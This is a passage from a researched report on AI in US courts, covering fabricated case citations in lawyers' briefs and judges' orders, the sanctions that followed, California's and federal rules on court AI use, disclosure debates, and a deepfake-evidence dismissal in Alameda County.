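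There is a practical case for expecting opposing lawyers to catch fabricated citations. They know the subject, have a strong motive to find mistakes and should be reading the cited cases anyway. The expectation is harder to defend from their client's point of view, since an innocent party pays for someone else's carelessness and may not get the money back. Self-represented opponents can't be expected to catch fabrications at all because, as Liu and colleagues note, people without lawyers generally have no access to commercial case databases.

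When nobody else catches the errors, courts must spend time finding them. In *Whiting* the judges had to check every citation, and the $15,000 fines were partly meant to reimburse the court for its time. In *Farris* the court also found the errors itself, and although the public didn't have to pay Howe, it still had to pay for a replacement. Judges complain that such work takes time from more pressing matters, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

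Software could take over some of this work, but it isn't cheap or reliable enough to do it alone. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 84 percent of the errors, taking about 15 steps per excerpt. Its overall score implies that only around four in ten of its warnings were correct, so a clerk would still have to check many false alarms. It was good at spotting cases that didn't exist and worst at spotting wrong page references, partly because free sources often lack page numbers.

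### Why Campos has never sanctioned a lawyer

Yvonne Campos had several reasons for not using the sanctions available to her, which include reporting a lawyer to the State Bar. She said she deals with many people and doesn't want a lawyer to feel antagonised and "come after" her. A lawyer she punished could also file a complaint against her with the Commission on Judicial Performance, "whether it was valid or not", and she "didn't want that headache". She said her philosophy is to "have a lot of grace and believe in karma."

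Campos admitted this beside Yew, who used to chair that commission. The Daily Journal doesn't report whether Yew responded. Campos was talking about lawyers' misconduct in general, and it isn't clear that any of the lawyers she spared had used AI. Felony arraignments involve few written briefs, so she may not see many fabricated citations.

Her fear of retaliation has some basis. After the Sixth Circuit ordered Irion and Egli to explain themselves, they accused the judges of secret communications and suggested that the clerk was deciding cases without them. They also petitioned the Supreme Court, without success. Bush answered them in a footnote running over two pages. He had life tenure and two colleagues on the case, while Campos sits alone, has to win elections and may see the same lawyers again next week. At 108 seconds a case, a one-hour sanctions hearing would also use up the time for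 33 arraignments.

But if a judge lets a lawyer off quietly, the next judge doesn't find out. The Sixth Circuit took into account that no court seemed to have dealt with misconduct by Howe before. A clean record means less if judges routinely decide that a sanction isn't worth the trouble. Clients can suffer as well. If the Sixth Circuit had shown Howe the grace Campos describes, Farris would have kept a lawyer who had misdescribed the main precedents in his appeal.

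A judge can issue a short written admonishment, as in *Dec*, instead of staying silent or imposing a $15,000 fine. This takes little time and leaves a record. The lawyer might still complain, but that would be risky because it would draw a disciplinary body's attention to the fabricated citation.

The argument for stiff penalties depends partly on whether they deter other lawyers, and there is little evidence on that. Bush wrote in *Whiting* that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate" because the cases kept coming, but new cases don't show that the fines had no effect. Far more lawyers used AI in 2026 than in 2023, when the judge in *Mata* imposed a $5,000 penalty, and there might have been even more fake citations without that fine and others like it. Even if small fines did fail, that wouldn't prove that large ones work.

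The decline in cases during 2026 came after *Whiting* and *Farris*, but the evidence fits Charlotin's explanation that the tools improved for everyone better than it fits the idea that tougher penalties were working. If penalties were the reason, lawyers should make up a shrinking share of the American cases, because self-represented litigants are much less likely to read about sanctions. Lawyers' share of the cumulative total hardly changed, from about 40 percent at the start of June to 39 percent in October. Cumulative totals change slowly, but lawyers still accounted for about 38 percent of the roughly 430 cases Charlotin added in between.

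Sanctions may have more influence on what lawyers do after they are caught. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. That court also wrote that an early admission and apology might have earned them a lighter penalty. A lawyer who reads those opinions has a good reason to own up quickly, which at least saves the court and the other side some of the work of investigating.

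## What happens when a judge signs an order that cites cases that do not exist?

In the best-documented American cases, the judges faced embarrassment but no announced discipline. The outcomes for their orders varied more. In March 2026, a California appeals court left one order in force because the losing side's lawyer had drafted it. In May, another appeals court threw out an order in which the trial judge had relied on a fake case despite a warning from one of the lawyers.

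Yvonne Campos's second example on the panel, after *Farris*, was the March decision *In re Domestic Partnership of Campos and Munoz*, which came from her own court in San Diego. The Campos in the title is Joan Pablo Torres Campos, not the panelist, and the opinion calls him Torres. He wanted to share a dog named Kyra with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. The commissioner who heard the dispute was named Lizbet Munoz, but the opinion mentions no connection between the two women.

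### From a Reddit article to a court order

The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, a set of materials for a panel discussion, includes the full opinion, which traces how two false citations reached the commissioner's order:

1. A Reddit article by a blogger called Sassafras Patterdale described *Marriage of Twigg* (1984) 34 Cal.3d 926 as a "watershed" custody decision of the California Supreme Court. The case at that page is really a criminal one, *People v. Mozingo*. A paralegal friend sent the article to Munoz.
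2. Munoz showed the article to her cousin Roxanne Chung Bonar, a lawyer who was representing her for free. Bonar cited *Twigg* in a letter refusing to share the dog, and added *Marriage of Teegarden* (1995). There is a real *Teegarden*, from 1986, but it is about financial support for a husband with lupus.
3. Munoz cited *Twigg* in a declaration, a written statement to the court. Torres disputed her account but didn't point out that the case was fake.
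4. On 19 September 2024 the commissioner heard from both of them, made no visitation order and told Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling.
5. Torres's lawyer submitted a proposed order that relied on both cases. The commissioner approved it as matching what she had decided at the hearing.

The losing side could write the order because the drafter's job is to record the ruling, not to argue with it. There is no transcript, so it's unclear whether the commissioner mentioned the cases aloud or Torres's lawyer copied them from Bonar's papers. Either way, Torres's lawyer should have looked them up and told the commissioner they weren't real.

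In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026) blames the problem on the way a false citation gains credibility with each official document it passes through. Bonar, for example, told the appeals court she had assumed someone had already vetted the citations because they were in the trial court's record.

### Why the order survived

Torres's appeal nearly ended before anyone spotted the fake cases. The appeals court dismissed it in August 2025 because he hadn't filed an opening brief. When he asked the court to revive it, Bonar cited both cases in her opposition, and the court refused. The opinion doesn't mention anyone at the appeals court questioning the citations at that stage.

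Torres tried again, and this time his lawyer said that the cases did not exist. Bonar called the claim "baseless" and accused the lawyer of incompetence. She also supplied two more false references for *Twigg* and a false date, 5 July 1984. She did not admit that *Twigg* was fictitious until the court had revived the appeal and ordered her to produce a copy of the decision. She later conceded that the extra details might have come from AI tools. It is still unknown where the blogger got *Twigg*.

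Justice Martin Buchanan, writing for a unanimous court on 5 March, had "no difficulty" concluding that the commissioner had erred. Trial judges have a lot of discretion over who gets a pet, but they abuse it if they rely on fictional cases for a material part of the decision, even if real law would have led to the same result.

The court upheld the order anyway, because Torres had forfeited the point. A party who doesn't object to an error in the trial court usually can't complain about it on appeal, and Torres's lawyer had written the error into the order herself. Torres also asked the court to set out factors for deciding pet custody, but it refused because he had provided no record of the hearing.

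The court fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar. It had fined another lawyer $1,500 for fake citations in an earlier case, but considered Bonar's conduct much worse because she had defended *Twigg* after learning of the problem and still hadn't fully explained where the extra details came from.

The forfeiture rule is hard on Torres, who lost his best argument because his lawyer didn't check two citations. But without the rule, a losing lawyer could notice a fake case, leave it in the order and raise it only on appeal. The court could have made an exception for Torres but declined because that would have excused his lawyer's failure. The order therefore remains in force, even though the only cases it cites don't exist.

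A Georgia murder case ended differently. Prosecutor Deborah Leslie drafted most of an order denying Hannah Payne a new trial, and the trial judge adopted it, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). Some of the cases Leslie had cited didn't exist. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court threw out the order, sent the case back and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. Unlike Torres, Payne was challenging an order that the other side had written.

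### What a judge has to check

Buchanan wrote that both the court and the parties must verify that the citations in every order are genuine and "truly stand for the propositions cited". So a judge must do more than confirm that a case exists. The real *Teegarden*, for example, would not have supported keeping a dog from Torres either.

In a footnote, the court recommended that the Judicial Council or another suitable committee consider rules on verifying citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft. On 13 March it added a passage about an existing standard, which advises California judges who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify the output, including material that others prepare for them. The court thought the standard seemed to cover only AI use by judges and their staff. It said checking lawyers' proposed orders was "equally important" for judges who don't use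 AI.

Mixon, a managing attorney at a different district of the same appeals court, read the standard more broadly than the court did. In a column published on the day of the modification, he wrote that the words about material from others cover a lawyer's proposed order. The court's reading fits the text better, since the standard is addressed to judges "using generative AI", and the commissioner may never have used generative AI.

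Campos went further than either of them, saying, in Saxena's paraphrase, that the case put judges on notice that signing AI-generated work without checking it is grounds for discipline. The opinion doesn't support that. The court didn't refer the commissioner to the Commission on Judicial Performance, and the only disciplinary step in the opinion is Bonar's referral to the State Bar. Saxena's statement that the court "reprimanded" a trial judge is also too strong, because a finding of legal error is not a reprimand. The commissioner, Lizbet Munoz, had become a Superior Court judge by the time the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) came out six days after the decision.

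A disciplinary body might still act against a judge who repeatedly signed orders without reading them, but it would need to rely on general rules of judicial conduct. In *Don't sign blind*, Barmann (2026), a supervising civil judge, takes the more defensible view that judges now share responsibility for verifying the law they rely on. According to the Daily Journal's *Bench & Bar* (2026), he sees institutional, reputational and appellate risks for judges who don't verify it.

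### A judge who had been warned

Buchanan was confident that the commissioner would have avoided the error if Torres's lawyer had objected in time. A case from Fresno shows that an objection doesn't always work.

In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother, Bethany, asked for a restraining order to protect her young son from his father, Rudy, whom she accused of hitting the boy. Rudy denied it, and after four days of evidence his lawyer filed a closing brief citing *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788, a case that doesn't exist. The date alone should have raised suspicion, because the Cal.App.5th series began in 2016.

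The brief also misstated the legal definition of abuse. California law lists four kinds, any of which is enough, and one is putting someone in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury. Rudy's lawyer treated that fear as required in every case. This was arguably the more serious mistake, because a judge who believed it could find that a father had hit his son and still refuse the order.

Bethany's lawyer promptly pointed out both errors. Judge Irene Luna ruled for Rudy anyway, in language taken almost word for word from his brief. She changed "Bethany" to "Mother" but kept the fake case, the wrong definition and a missing space after a section symbol, which led the appeals court to suspect copying and pasting. She never answered Bethany's request for a formal statement of the reasons for the decision.

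On 28 May 2026 the appeals court reversed the ruling, citing *Campos and Munoz*, and sent the case back to a different trial judge. The court quoted the rules against misleading a court but did not sanction Rudy's lawyer. The decision is unpublished, so other litigants generally can't cite it as precedent. The reversal came 17 months after Luna's ruling, which is a long time for a child to wait to learn whether he should have had protection.

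Torres and Bethany both lost in the trial court based on a fake case. The main legal difference was that Bethany's lawyer had complained, which didn't change Luna's mind but preserved Bethany's right to appeal.

### The Wingate and Neals orders

The mistakes of the federal judges Henry Wingate and Julien Neals came from their own chambers, not from a lawyer's draft. The published lists of errors don't include any wholly invented cases.

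| | Wingate, Mississippi | Neals, New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Case | *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* | *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation* |
| Decision | Paused a state ban on diversity programmes in public schools | Refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit |
| Issued | 20 July 2025 | 30 June 2025 |
| Withdrawn or replaced | 23 July 2025 | 23 July 2025 |
| Who used AI | A law clerk | A law school intern |
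| Tool | Perplexity | ChatGPT |

Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties, misquoted the state law and relied on declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the case. Neals's opinion attributed false quotations to the defendants and to earlier court decisions. It also said that judges had refused to dismiss lawsuits that they had in fact dismissed, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. In both cases, the defendants' lawyers found the mistakes.

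Wingate at first refused to explain the errors, writing that they were "clerical" and that no further explanation was warranted. He removed the original order from the public docket, replaced it with a corrected version that the Senate committee calls "backdated", and denied the state's request to preserve the original. On 6 October Grassley (2025), the committee's chairman, sent him nine questions, including how his "clerical" errors differed from those in another of his cases, in which a magistrate judge had made a lawyer explain under oath how non-existent authorities got into a brief.

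In his reply, Wingate (2025) said that the clerk had used Perplexity to compile public information from the docket. He used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm information rather than a flaw in the legal reasoning. He didn't address the comparison with the lawyer. The comparison is fair because lawyers who cite fake cases have typically also failed to confirm information, and courts don't accept that as an excuse.

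Neals (2025) said that his intern had broken both his rules and the law school's. Both judges wrote that their standard practice was "several levels of review", and both called the withdrawn decision "a draft that should have never been docketed". The matching wording suggests that the same person helped them, perhaps someone at the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which received both letters and passed them on. This makes the accounts less useful as independent evidence, though it doesn't make them false. Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft came to be posted.

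The judges handled the public record differently. Neals wrote in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft and withdrawn it. Grassley complained that Wingate's replacement order did not mention the original or the change. Wingate answered that the docket showed the replacement and that leaving a flawed order in public view might have misled people, including self-represented litigants, into citing it. He could have addressed that risk by stamping "withdrawn" on every page. The original is still public only because a copy is attached to a motion.

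Both judges changed their procedures. Neals put in writing an AI ban that he had previously only told staff about, and he strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before he sees it, and staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it. The printouts should reveal a false quotation, but they wouldn't have exposed the four declarations in the Mississippi order. To catch those, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the case file.

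Law professors predicted in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* that neither judge would face discipline. Grassley commended the judges for admitting their mistakes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) pointed out to Grassley that the federal courts had already told users, in interim guidance issued in July 2025, to verify everything AI produced.

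### Checking citations on a crowded docket

Wingate's system needs two law clerks, and many state trial judges have none. But most documents on a crowded docket, such as orders that set a hearing date or record a plea, cite no cases, so the judge can concentrate on the few that do. If a family judge signs 30 proposed orders a week, six of them cite two cases each, and looking up a case takes two minutes, the searches would take 24 minutes a week. Reading the cases properly would take much longer, but a quick search would have exposed *Twigg*.

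Judges can also make lawyers do more of the checking, for example by requiring a copy of each cited case with a proposed order. A new legal requirement to hyperlink case law has a similar aim. Mealey's reports that lawyers are divided over it, with some worried about the extra burden and unsure that it will solve the problem. A link at least saves the judge a search, and a lawyer who tried to link to *Twigg* would have found either *People v. Mozingo* or no case at all.

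A judge could strike the citations to nonexistent cases from a proposed order, but if those cases had influenced the decision, that would be worse than leaving them in. The order would still rest on false law, and the appeals court would find it harder to detect this.

How much software can help depends on the error:

| Error | Where it occurred | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Campos and Munoz*, *Contreras* | Match the name and page number against a case database |
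| Invented quotation | Neals | Search the text of the cited case |
| Wrong outcome of a real case | Neals | Read the case |
| Wrong statement of a statute | *Contreras*, Wingate | Read the statute |
| People who aren't in the case | Wingate | Compare the order with the case file |

Ordinary software can do the first two checks without generative AI, and court staff could run them before a proposed order reaches the judge. The other three usually require some understanding of the text. AI can help with those, but it also raises false alarms, as GPT-5 did in Liu and colleagues' test. False alarms would be a nuisance in a long brief, but in an order that cites two cases, someone could check one in a few minutes.

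It is risky to ask a generative tool whether a case is real and accept its answer without opening the case. Law360's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations that came from a leading legal research tool. In *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, Judge Schlegel accepts AI as an aid to checking citations but says that judges should never rely on it alone. He adds that a judge's mistake can do more damage than a lawyer's because it can become precedent.

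Wingate and Neals both had citation-checking software with AI built in, and their clerks were supposed to verify its results, but both drafts went out before anyone had done that review. In Fresno, Bethany's lawyer had already told Luna about the fake case, so she didn't need software to find it.

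## Which rules applied to judges and lawyers who used AI?

By 16 April 2026, California had a binding rule on AI for its courts and a standard for its judges, the federal courts had interim guidance, and lawyers had two sets of ethics advice in addition to much older duties. The rules were weakest on using AI to decide cases, where judges had little except advice. Saxena opened his report on the panel by writing that AI was arriving in American courtrooms before the rules governing it, which had been true of California in 2024 but no longer was.

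| Document | Whom it covers | Binding? | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Rule of Court 10.430 (2025) | Court staff, and judges when they aren't deciding cases | Yes | Each court, under its own policy |
| California Standard 10.80 (2025) | Judges deciding cases | No | Nobody, unless the judge also breaks an ethics rule |
| Federal interim guidance (2025) | Federal judges and staff | No | Nobody, unless a court has made its own policy |
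| State Bar of California guidance (2023) | California lawyers | No | The State Bar, if the lawyer also breaks a conduct rule |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024) | Lawyers nationally | No | State disciplinary bodies, on the same condition |

### California's rule for courts

California courts began using AI before the state had a rule for it. Of the 45 courts that answered a September 2024 survey, 38 were using generative AI or planned to, according to Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025). A task force set up by the chief justice produced a model policy in February 2025, and the Judicial Council of California announced that the task force hoped to follow it with a rule and a standard. The council adopted both on 18 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 September, seven and a half months before the panel.

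The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains the text of both. Under Rule 10.430, every state court that doesn't ban generative AI had to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy has to cover everything that staff do with AI, and what judges do with it outside their "adjudicative role". It must:

- forbid anyone to enter confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a public AI system;
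- require users to take reasonable steps to verify what the AI produces and correct its errors;
- forbid unlawful discrimination, and require reasonable steps to remove biased or offensive content;
- require a label on any work for the public that consists entirely of AI output, naming the system used.

An earlier draft applied only to courts that permitted AI. Judge Karnow of San Francisco pointed out that a court could say nothing about AI, leaving its staff to use it without a policy. The task force agreed and closed the gap, according to its report in the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). The Los Angeles court wanted six months to set up the tools it would need to enforce a policy, and the task force moved the deadline from September to December. That exchange supports Erica Yew's account that guidance came faster than the infrastructure to carry it out.

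San Diego almost certainly needed a policy, because the court gave its judges Copilot and so evidently hadn't banned generative AI. Bray's *New 2026 Court Rules Revamp California Civil Litigation* (2025) reports that no other California court had banned it by early December 2025 either. It is unclear whether San Diego met the deadline. Neither press account of the panel mentions a San Diego policy, and CalMatters found that most superior courts had one, but it didn't list those courts. Law360's *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026) reports that most of the 58 superior courts had chosen to allow generative AI. The rule sets no penalty for a court that missed the deadline.

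Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Policy for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adopted on the last permitted day, is typical. It mostly repeats the rule, but it also tells users to opt out of data collection where they can and names products that count as generative AI, including Claude, ChatGPT, CoCounsel and the AI answers in Google search.

*California Judicial Council implements rule for generative artificial intelligence use in court* (So, 2025) lists Illinois, Delaware and Arizona as other states with court rules or policies on AI, and New York, Georgia and Connecticut as considering them. New York's courts adopted an interim policy in October 2025 that limits judges and staff to approved AI products.

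### Why judges got a standard instead of a rule

Standard 10.80 covers judges who use AI to decide cases. It deals with the same risks as the rule but uses "should" where the rule uses "must". The difference is deliberate, because California's standards of judicial administration are only recommendations. A research attorney who pastes a sealed psychiatric report into a public chatbot has broken court policy, while a judge who does the same has ignored a recommendation and may also have broken a confidentiality law.

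Many of the 19 comments on the draft asked for stricter rules, and six called for a complete ban on AI in tasks such as writing opinions and orders. The task force answered in its report to the Judicial Council of California that such bans are hard to word. One commenter wanted to stop judges from using AI for anything that might affect the substance of a decision. That would rule out legal research products from established publishers, and even a grammar checker if it ran on a language model. The task force also thought any list of approved tools and uses would go out of date.

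Those objections are good against a broad ban but weaker against a narrow one, such as a rule that judges may not ask AI who should win. The task force itself thought that the Code of Judicial Ethics, which does bind judges, "likely" prohibits having AI decide issues or write opinions. The code requires judges to decide cases personally and to consider only the evidence properly before them. The task force left further guidance to the state Supreme Court's ethics committees.

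"Likely" gives little guidance to a judge in the Los Angeles pilot, who edits a tentative ruling that Learned Hand has drafted. If she rewrites most of it, few people would say that the software wrote her ruling, but if she changes only two commas, the software did write it. Neither the rule nor the standard specifies how much editing between those extremes is enough.

The task force also declined to define "adjudicative role", so each judge decides whether a task falls under the binding policy or the standard. Ruling on a motion is clearly part of the role, and drafting a speech is not. Asking AI to put 130 cases in order is harder to classify, especially if the order affects who waits in custody until the afternoon.

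### A child support sum

Some of Campos's colleagues use Claude to check child support calculations, according to the Daily Journal. Suppose a father takes home $6,000 a month and has the child 20 percent of the time, and the mother takes home $3,000. For one child at that level of income, California's formula gives:

0.25 × (1 + 0.20) × ($6,000 − 0.20 × $9,000) = $1,260 a month

A judge might reasonably want a second opinion, because one who left out the 1.20 would get $1,050, and the mother would lose $210 every month until someone noticed.

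Setting child support is part of deciding a case, so Standard 10.80 applies. It advises the judge not to enter nonpublic or personal identifying information into a public AI system. This includes "financial information", which makes up almost all of a child support calculation.

A system counts as public if anyone outside the court can see what the court enters, or can use it to train AI. Claude is therefore public if the judge's account settings let the company train on her conversations, but it may not be if a contract rules that out. On a strict reading, it could still be public because some of the company's staff may be able to see the data, but that reading would make almost any cloud product public, including the research tools that the task force expected courts to use.

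Leaving out the names solves most of the privacy problem. Claude needs only two incomes, a percentage and the number of children, and nobody could identify a family from those. The standard makes no exception for anonymous figures, but it lists financial information as a kind of "personal identifying information", and figures that identify nobody hardly fit that description. The parents' pay slips would fit it, because they show who the parents are.

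The judge doesn't have to tell the parents. The standard suggests that judges consider disclosure when AI creates content for the public, but here AI only checked a number. Disclosure also wouldn't be required if a research attorney ran the check under the binding policy, because the order wouldn't consist entirely of AI output.

The judge is responsible for checking the result. If Claude returns $1,260 and her own figure was $1,050, she has to work out which is wrong before she changes the order. If the two match, she can be somewhat more confident in the arithmetic, but not in the inputs.

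A law from the 1990s may matter more here than either of the AI documents. Section 3830 of California's Family Code bars courts from using software to help determine child support unless the software meets Judicial Council standards, which is why judges use certified calculators. A judge could argue that checking a finished figure isn't determining it, but that argument gets weaker if she changes the figure because of what Claude told her. She would be safer running the numbers through a second certified calculator, and the state provides one free online.

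### Should judges tell the parties?

The task force narrowed California's disclosure requirement before the council adopted it. The draft required courts to disclose AI use whenever AI produced a "substantial portion" of a work for the public. Twelve commenters asked for changes. Some wanted courts to disclose every use, some wanted no requirement, and many asked what "substantial" meant. The task force changed "substantial portion" to "entirely", so a staff member who edits an AI text before publishing it may not have to mention the AI.

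The Los Angeles and Riverside courts adopted that minimum. LAist reports that litigants therefore cannot tell whether the court used Learned Hand in their case.

The argument for telling lawyers that software summarised the evidence is partly practical. Lawyers who know can use the hearing to ask about anything the summary left out, while those who don't will probably assume that the judge read any document it omitted and found it unimportant.

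The argument is also about trust. Schwartz, the California civil judge, writes that secrecy magnifies people's legitimate concerns. If courts won't explain what the software does, the public may imagine something worse.

The usual argument against requiring judges to disclose their use of AI is that they don't disclose how their clerks help them either, and Schwartz concedes that they don't. A litigant never finds out whether a ruling began as a clerk's memo or how much of it the judge rewrote, but the judge signs the ruling and is responsible for it. If that is enough when a clerk writes the draft, it is hard to see why a draft written by software should need a label.

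The task force also replied that labels can mislead. In its report to the Judicial Council of California, it worried that people would take a disclosure to mean that the work was unreliable or that no human had been involved, even if the label explained otherwise. Staff might then stop using helpful tools to avoid the label. One superior court warned that disclosure could sometimes "impose an undue administrative burden without meaningfully enhancing public trust or accountability".

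The comparison with clerks is fair up to a point. People know that judges have clerks, but few people in Los Angeles know that their court is testing a private company's software. Clerks also work for the court under its rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A clerk with a financial interest in a case would have to stay out of it, but litigants can't object to a similar conflict at a vendor they have never heard of.

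Schwartz's own proposal avoids most of these problems. She would have courts publish what their AI products can do and what limits they have placed on them. This wouldn't label individual rulings, so it would mostly resolve the task force's worry about stigma. In individual cases, she would have judges consider disclosure when they use AI in a way litigants wouldn't reasonably expect. A grammar check doesn't meet that test, but in 2026 a tentative ruling drafted by software probably does.

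Rule 10.430 already lets courts adopt policies stricter than the state minimum. The task force planned to revisit disclosure once it knew more about how courts were using AI.

### Federal judges

The federal judiciary issued its interim guidance in July 2025, too late for Neals and probably for Wingate. The judiciary didn't publish it, and its contents became public only that October, through the Administrative Office's letter to Senator Grassley.

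Under the guidance, judges should not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and should independently verify everything it produces. The guidance also suggests that judges consider whether to disclose that they used AI. It is advisory, and the judiciary encouraged individual courts to write their own policies. About a quarter of the judges in the Northwestern survey had no official AI policy for their own chambers.

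The guidance has the same gap as California's standard. A judge can let AI write a draft as long as she still makes the decision, but it is up to her to recognize when she no longer does. Litigants are also worse off than in California, where they can at least read the standard and quote it to the judge.

Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, said in September 2026 that the group had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, one of which became the July guidance. He expected further work to appear within a year, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that summarised a Reuters report.

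Some federal courts have approved AI for narrow tasks. The Ninth Circuit uses it to turn handwritten filings into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use it to check whether tens of thousands of appeal documents meet filing requirements. These are sensible places to start because a person can compare the typed text with the handwriting, and a lawyer can complain if the software wrongly flags a brief.

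Formal federal rules look further away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a process held up by concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. By November 2026, officials were moving towards shelving the project. Judges who want practical help can use a new guide by current and former judges and academics, covered in Law360 Pulse's *How Judges Can Face 'Fear Of The Unknown' In Using AI*, but they don't have to follow it.

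### Lawyers

Saxena's opening line is least accurate for lawyers, who had duties of competence and honesty to the court long before ChatGPT. A lawyer who cites a fake case breaches those duties, and courts have readily punished lawyers for it. The newer guidance mostly explains how the duties apply to AI.

The State Bar of California approved its guidance in November 2023, five months after the sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers must check AI output, including citations, and correct any errors before filing it. They must not put a client's confidential information into a tool that lacks adequate protection. They may charge for time spent writing prompts and checking the results, but not for the hours AI saved them.

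The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, gives similar advice to lawyers across the country but is firmer on consent. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. A lawyer who bills by the hour and finishes a five-hour job in 15 minutes can bill for 15 minutes.

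Neither document requires lawyers to disclose their AI use to the court or the other side unless another rule does. Under Opinion 512, how much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer could take this as permission to check CoCounsel's work less carefully than ChatGPT's, which would have been a mistake in *Farris*. The California appeals court was stricter in *Noland*, where it told lawyers to read every case they cite.

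Guidance from the State Bar and the ABA is only advisory. When a California lawyer breaks the underlying conduct rules, the State Bar brings charges in its own court, and the state Supreme Court has the final say on suspension or disbarment. One such case was under way in July 2026 against a lawyer accused of using non-existent citations drafted with AI. The judge declined to send the lawyer to an alternative discipline programme and doubted there could be grounds for it, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*.

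None of this covers people without lawyers, who account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Local courts have begun to adopt rules that do. San Mateo County Superior Court's *Court Policy on the Use of Generative AI for Court Filings* applies to everyone who submits documents, with or without a lawyer. Anyone who files AI-generated material in the Santa Clara County Superior Court, where Yew used to sit, certifies under a local rule that it is accurate.

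Santa Clara also requires people to disclose AI-generated text, recordings or images in *ex parte* filings, which are usually urgent requests that leave the other side little or no time to respond. The rule makes sense here because the judge may be the only person who checks the filing before the ruling. But it is odd that a tenant who uses ChatGPT to write an urgent request to delay an eviction has to tell the court, when a judge who uses it to help write the ruling only has to consider telling the tenant.

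California may soon add AI to its binding rules for lawyers. According to the State Bar of California, it was taking public comments on AI amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct on the day of the panel, with a deadline of 4 May 2026. The state Supreme Court would have to approve any change.

The legislature has its own bill, SB 574, which covers lawyers and arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties can hire instead of going to court. It would forbid arbitrators to delegate their decisions to generative AI, a stricter rule than California has set for its judges. *California's New AI Law*, a blog post by the transcription company Rev, treats the bill as already in force, but the post is weak evidence that the governor signed it.

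## What did the panel say about AI-made evidence?

Erica Yew warned that courts face both deepfakes offered as genuine evidence and genuine evidence that the other side falsely calls a deepfake. She expected people to become almost unable to tell the two apart. She is probably right about anyone who relies only on watching a video, but judges have other ways to detect a fake. By early December 2026, a federal committee had drafted two evidence rules on AI, but neither was in force.

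Falsely claiming that evidence is fake takes no technical skill. A driver filmed running a red light can call the video AI-generated, and the other side may then have to pay an expert to defend it. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defence lawyers have begun using this "deepfake defense". Researchers call the advantage this defense gives a dishonest person the "liar's dividend", which Yew described to Thomson Reuters as a current challenge. Better deepfakes make the excuse more believable, even when the evidence is genuine.

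### The Alameda County case

Saxena does not name the case in Yew's example, but the court, the self-represented plaintiffs, the video testimony and the dismissal all match *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*. Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Alameda County Superior Court dismissed that lawsuit on 9 September 2025.

Ariel and Maridol Mendones had asked for summary judgment that March. Their exhibits included two videos of a woman they identified as a witness, Geri Haas. According to the judge's order, which Berman quotes in a commentary for EDRM, the woman spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a person would, and moved her mouth out of time with the words. The video also looped. Another exhibit seemed to show the real Haas, whose accent, gestures and choice of words were "vastly different".

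At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. Kolakowski then ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. Mendones replied that the videos did involve AI but that Haas had supplied them. The judge didn't believe her. According to one video's metadata (the information a file carries about how and when it was made), it was filmed on an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features.

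The point about the phone is weaker than it looks. Many AI video tools run on websites, so making a deepfake doesn't require Apple's features. Kolakowski also suspected that someone had added to the metadata later, which makes it poor evidence of which phone was used, if any. The comparison with the real Haas is much more convincing.

Other exhibits were cruder. A doorbell camera photograph showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. Two screenshots of messages, supposedly from Instagram and Zoom, had the same menu bar. Kolakowski suspected four more items but wrote that she lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

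She considered several penalties before dismissing the case. A fine seemed too light, because the plaintiffs had gone further than citing fictitious cases. She could have excluded the fakes or decided particular issues against the plaintiffs, but she called that "effectively toothless" because other fakes might go undetected. It would also have left the plaintiffs little worse off than if they had never submitted fakes. Referring them for prosecution would have been too severe and would not have repaired the harm to the lawsuit.

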